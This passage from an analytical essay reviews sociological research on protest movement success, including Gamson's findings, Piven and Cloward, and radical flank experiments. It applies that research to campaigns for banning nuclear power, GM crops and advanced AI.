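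In Gamson's study, groups that wanted to replace or destroy their opponent rarely succeeded, and groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Successful groups also tended to have a central leadership, written rules and a list of members. About 43 per cent of the groups split, and those groups did worse. The Clamshell Alliance, which had thirteen regions, made decisions by consensus and split in 1979, had nearly every feature that Gamson associated with failure.

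Groups that used force or other disruptive tactics did better than average, though nonviolent pressure was more strongly linked to success than violence was. Gamson thought violence might be as much a symptom of success as a cause, since a group that expects to win is more willing to fight.

Gamson printed his data in the book, so other sociologists could test his conclusions with better statistics. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, confirmed that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Such a threat was the most important factor they found, ahead of the number of a group's allies, its unity and how limited its goals were. They wrote that violence did little to help predict a group's fate, because established groups reacted to it so unpredictably. This is more cautious than Giugni suggests when he counts them among the scholars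 who supported Gamson on violence.

In 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found that protesters' success depended more on their own beliefs, goals and organisation than on third parties or the situation. Support from third parties helped most groups, but not those that wanted a revolution or the removal of their opponent. Giugni's longer review, also called *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how a third team repeated the analysis in 1992 with three versions of the data. That team also found that groups were less likely to win new advantages if they had split or wanted to displace their opponent. Jack Goldstone, the main dissenter, denied that organisation and tactics made any difference, but his objection does not apply to the finding about displacement.

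The sample is a bigger problem. Many of the 53 groups were trade unions, and a union normally wants a better contract from an employer, who has to stay in business to honour it. Unions can also strike, so some of the apparent advantage of modest goals may come from being a union. The period Gamson studied also ended in 1945, before there were campaigns against nuclear power stations.

### Displacing an opponent and banning a product

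A movement can demand a ban on a technology without threatening to displace anyone. An opponent is displaced when it loses its position or ceases to exist, as when protesters bring down a government. In a 2016 article on how movements succeed, Fishman and Everson distinguish displacing people in power from two more common routes, disruption and what they call "conversation", in which protesters influence officials who remain in office.

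A technology can be abolished without displacing its backers. After Austria banned nuclear power, the chancellor who had lost the referendum stayed in office, and the reactor's owners went on to build another power station. Monsanto likewise kept selling seed in America after losing nearly all its prospective market among European farmers.

A ban is closer to displacement when less of the opponent's business would survive it. A ban limited to future superintelligence would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with their existing products. The Sanders and Casar bill might not, because it seems to cover the leading models already on sale. Gamson's results suggest the narrower ban has much better prospects, although both are demands for abolition.

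Gamson's finding about single demands may even favour campaigners for a ban. "No new reactors" is one demand, whereas a programme of inspections, training, liability and evacuation plans contains several. PauseAI's leaders make a similar case for asking only for a pause. But Gamson counted demands without measuring their size, so his result cannot show that one large demand does better than one small one.

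### Why organisations become more moderate

Organisations sometimes drop a radical demand for reasons, such as money, that have little to do with its merits or prospects. The sociologist Herbert Haines tracked outside donations to the main civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outsiders gave far more as the movement became more militant, and most of the new money went to moderate groups. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had organised sit-ins and then took up Black Power, lost much of its outside support.

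This gives a group that depends on outside donors a strong reason to sound moderate. A group can avoid the pressure by raising money from its own supporters, as the Union of Concerned Scientists eventually did, but it may then raise very little. The goals of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) became more radical even as the new money came in, though less so than those of the newer groups. Haines's evidence cannot show whether donors were reacting to radical demands or to radical tactics, because the two appeared together in the late 1960s.

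Earlier sociologists, following Max Weber and Robert Michels, thought moderation was more or less inevitable. They argued that a successful protest group acquires offices, salaries and leaders who want to keep their jobs, and who gradually put the organisation's survival ahead of its aims. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied in 1966 that groups did not always moderate, and that much depended on their leaders, members and rivals. Competition could push an organisation towards more radical aims, and a split could produce a faction more radical than the original group.

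Organisations often outlive their aims, whether or not they achieve them. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, raised the money for research on a polio vaccine. When the vaccine worked, the foundation kept its volunteers and turned to birth defects. The Townsend organisation, which never won the pension it sought, ran social events and sold vitamins as it declined.

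This may give professional campaigners a reason to prefer safeguards. A permanent ban can leave a campaign with nothing to do, while someone has to check for decades whether companies obey a safety rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists has done this kind of work since the 1970s. Somebody outside the industry has to do it, so it would be unfair to call it self-interest, but volunteers who want their campaign to end have less reason to choose a remedy that requires permanent staff.

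### Piven and Cloward's case against organisation

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward concluded that building large membership organisations works against a movement's aims. They studied movements of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the later campaign for welfare rights, in which they had taken part.

Piven and Cloward argue that because institutions depend on poor people to work, pay rent and obey the law, poor people can sometimes force concessions from those in power by refusing. Leaders who believe that strength comes from membership spend their time recruiting and raising money instead. They then turn to wealthy donors, who pay only as long as the organisation helps to prevent unrest. In their work on welfare, Piven and Cloward added that governments usually withdraw their concessions once the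 unrest subsides.

Gamson's results seem to contradict them, because his bureaucratic and centralised groups did better. A study of fifteen organisations of homeless people by Daniel Cress and David Snow (2000) also seems to contradict them. All five successful organisations had lasted at least a year, held regular meetings and run campaigns. Formal organisations also seem better at keeping what a movement has already won.

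But when Mirowsky and Ross separated Gamson's two kinds of success, acceptance and new advantages, they found that bureaucracy and central leadership helped groups win acceptance but did not help them win new advantages. Central leadership probably helps with acceptance because officials find it easier to deal with a group that has an identifiable leader. The finding supports much of Piven and Cloward's argument. For critics of a technology, it means that a seat on an advisory committee is poor evidence that the committee will do what they want.

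The evidence on whether disruption works is mixed. Giugni reports that violent strikes were less successful than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, while a study of French strikes found the opposite. Research on the American riots of the 1960s is also inconsistent. Circumstances probably explain some of the disagreement. Successful homeless groups either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that already took homelessness seriously. A study of 212 American protests found that disruption worked better when third parties were uninvolved or unsympathetic, and worse when protesters might have won third parties over.

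Most critics of technology cannot use the power that Piven and Cloward described, because they have no cooperation to withdraw. People who don't work at a reactor, for example, cannot stop it by going on strike. Several of the more successful campaigns found allies who could withhold cooperation. British supermarkets stopped buying genetically modified (GM) ingredients, and Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham nuclear plant. Employees of AI companies also have this power, although OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive.

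### Experiments on radical flanks

Historical cases such as the NAACP's cannot isolate the effect of radicals on moderates, because too much else was changing. Researchers can use experiments to isolate at least the effect on public opinion. They describe the same moderate group to every participant, vary what they say about a second group in the same movement, and compare how much support the moderates receive.

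*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports the most useful experiments on the choice between reform and abolition. The two online studies, one about animal rights and one about climate change, had 2,772 participants in all. Each involved a moderate group and a second group, whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied separately. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

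Demanding a ban does not necessarily make a safety rule look reasonable, and an earlier study may help explain why. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After the students refused, half of them agreed to take some young offenders to the zoo, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the smaller request. In a second experiment, the method failed when a different person made the smaller request, presumably because the students no longer saw it as a concession. Radicals and moderates are also different people, so moderates may get no credit for asking for less.

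Lawmakers may react differently from people reading about protesters online. Proposition 15 gave California's legislators a practical reason to compromise, which participants in an online study don't have. The experiment therefore counts against a radical flank effect of demands on public opinion, but it provides little evidence about how demands affect bargaining.

The other experiments and surveys mostly concern tactics. Dasch's *The Radical Flank* (2024) reports two experiments she ran with three colleagues. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a protest movement whose groups were all peaceful, all violent or some of each. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a British campaign to stop a university cutting its sustainable catering. Reading about a violent group alongside a peaceful one made them more willing to join or give money to the peaceful one. In the second,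 455 people read about opponents of fracking in the United States. Here the contrast mainly reduced support for the violent group, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly.

A survey in Britain tested the idea on a real protest in November 2022, when members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil identified more strongly with Friends of the Earth. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and might explain part of the rise. In any case, Just Stop Oil was radical mainly in its methods, since Friends of the Earth shared its central demand for an end to new oil and gas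 licences.

Other studies have found that extreme tactics can reduce support for a movement. A riot broke out in Barcelona in May 2016 during a survey, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza could compare the answers of people interviewed before and after it. The riot reduced support for 15-M, a large and mostly peaceful movement against austerity, by an average of 12 percentage points. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff also found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads made people less likely to support the movement that used them.

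These results can be reconciled because Feinberg and his colleagues measured support for the protesters who blocked the road, while Simpson's study measured support for a separate group that did not. Radicals can make themselves unpopular and their moderate allies more popular at the same time. In Barcelona, however, people seem to have blamed the wider movement for the riot, so moderates probably benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals.

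Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined the outcomes of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or win independence. Armed groups fighting for the same cause gave these campaigns no overall advantage. Campaigns with such groups also tended to attract fewer participants, which lowered their chances of success. The comparison with critics of technology is limited, because few of them are trying to overthrow a government and even fewer have an armed wing.

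Ozden and Glover, in *What makes a protest movement successful*, rate the evidence that a nonviolent radical flank helps as weaker than the evidence for nonviolence and large numbers. This judgement is fair, and fairly frank given that James Ozden also worked on the Just Stop Oil survey. Experts lean the same way on demands. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, above having ambitious goals. Their opinion is informed, but much of it presumably rests on the same thin evidence.

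No published experiment seems to have tested a radical flank in AI, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell some people about a campaign to ban superintelligence and others about a campaign for voluntary standards, vary whether the campaigners marched peacefully or blocked an office, and then ask everyone whether they support compulsory audits of AI companies. If the result on agendas holds for AI, PauseAI's demand for a halt will do little to increase support for audits as long as its members keep obeying the law. A threat from someone like the activist whom OpenAI feared in November 2025 might do more to make other critics look moderate, or it might discredit them all, as the Barcelona riot did.

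### Victories that leave a movement worse off

Public support when a movement wins does not guarantee that its gains will last. Bert Useem and Jack Goldstone compared protests over racism at Yale University and the University of Missouri, where students made similar demands and won much of what they asked for. At Yale, the two heads of a residential college stepped down, and the university renamed another college that had honoured a defender of slavery. At Missouri, the university's president and the campus chancellor resigned, and the governing board promised new policies and money.

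Afterwards, Yale set up a procedure that students, alumni and donors could all accept for reconsidering the names of buildings. In Missouri, the dispute angered state legislators, who punished the university financially, and the bad publicity put off applicants. The university ended up with fewer Black students and less money to teach them. Useem and Goldstone conclude that a movement has to consider everyone with a stake in the dispute, because others can undo what its immediate opponent has conceded.

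Two universities are not much evidence, and Missouri was more exposed than Yale. It depends on a legislature that had its own quarrel with the protesters, while Yale is private and extremely rich. But critics of technology have faced the same problem. Mendocino's ban on GM crops and Denton's ban on fracking both provoked state laws against such bans, so campaigners elsewhere lost the option of a local ban before they had used it.

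Milder demands are not necessarily safer from this sort of reaction. Vermont's label law gave large companies across the country a reason to lobby Congress, which soon overrode the law. Austria had no working reactor for anyone to defend, and its complete ban on nuclear power has lasted for decades.
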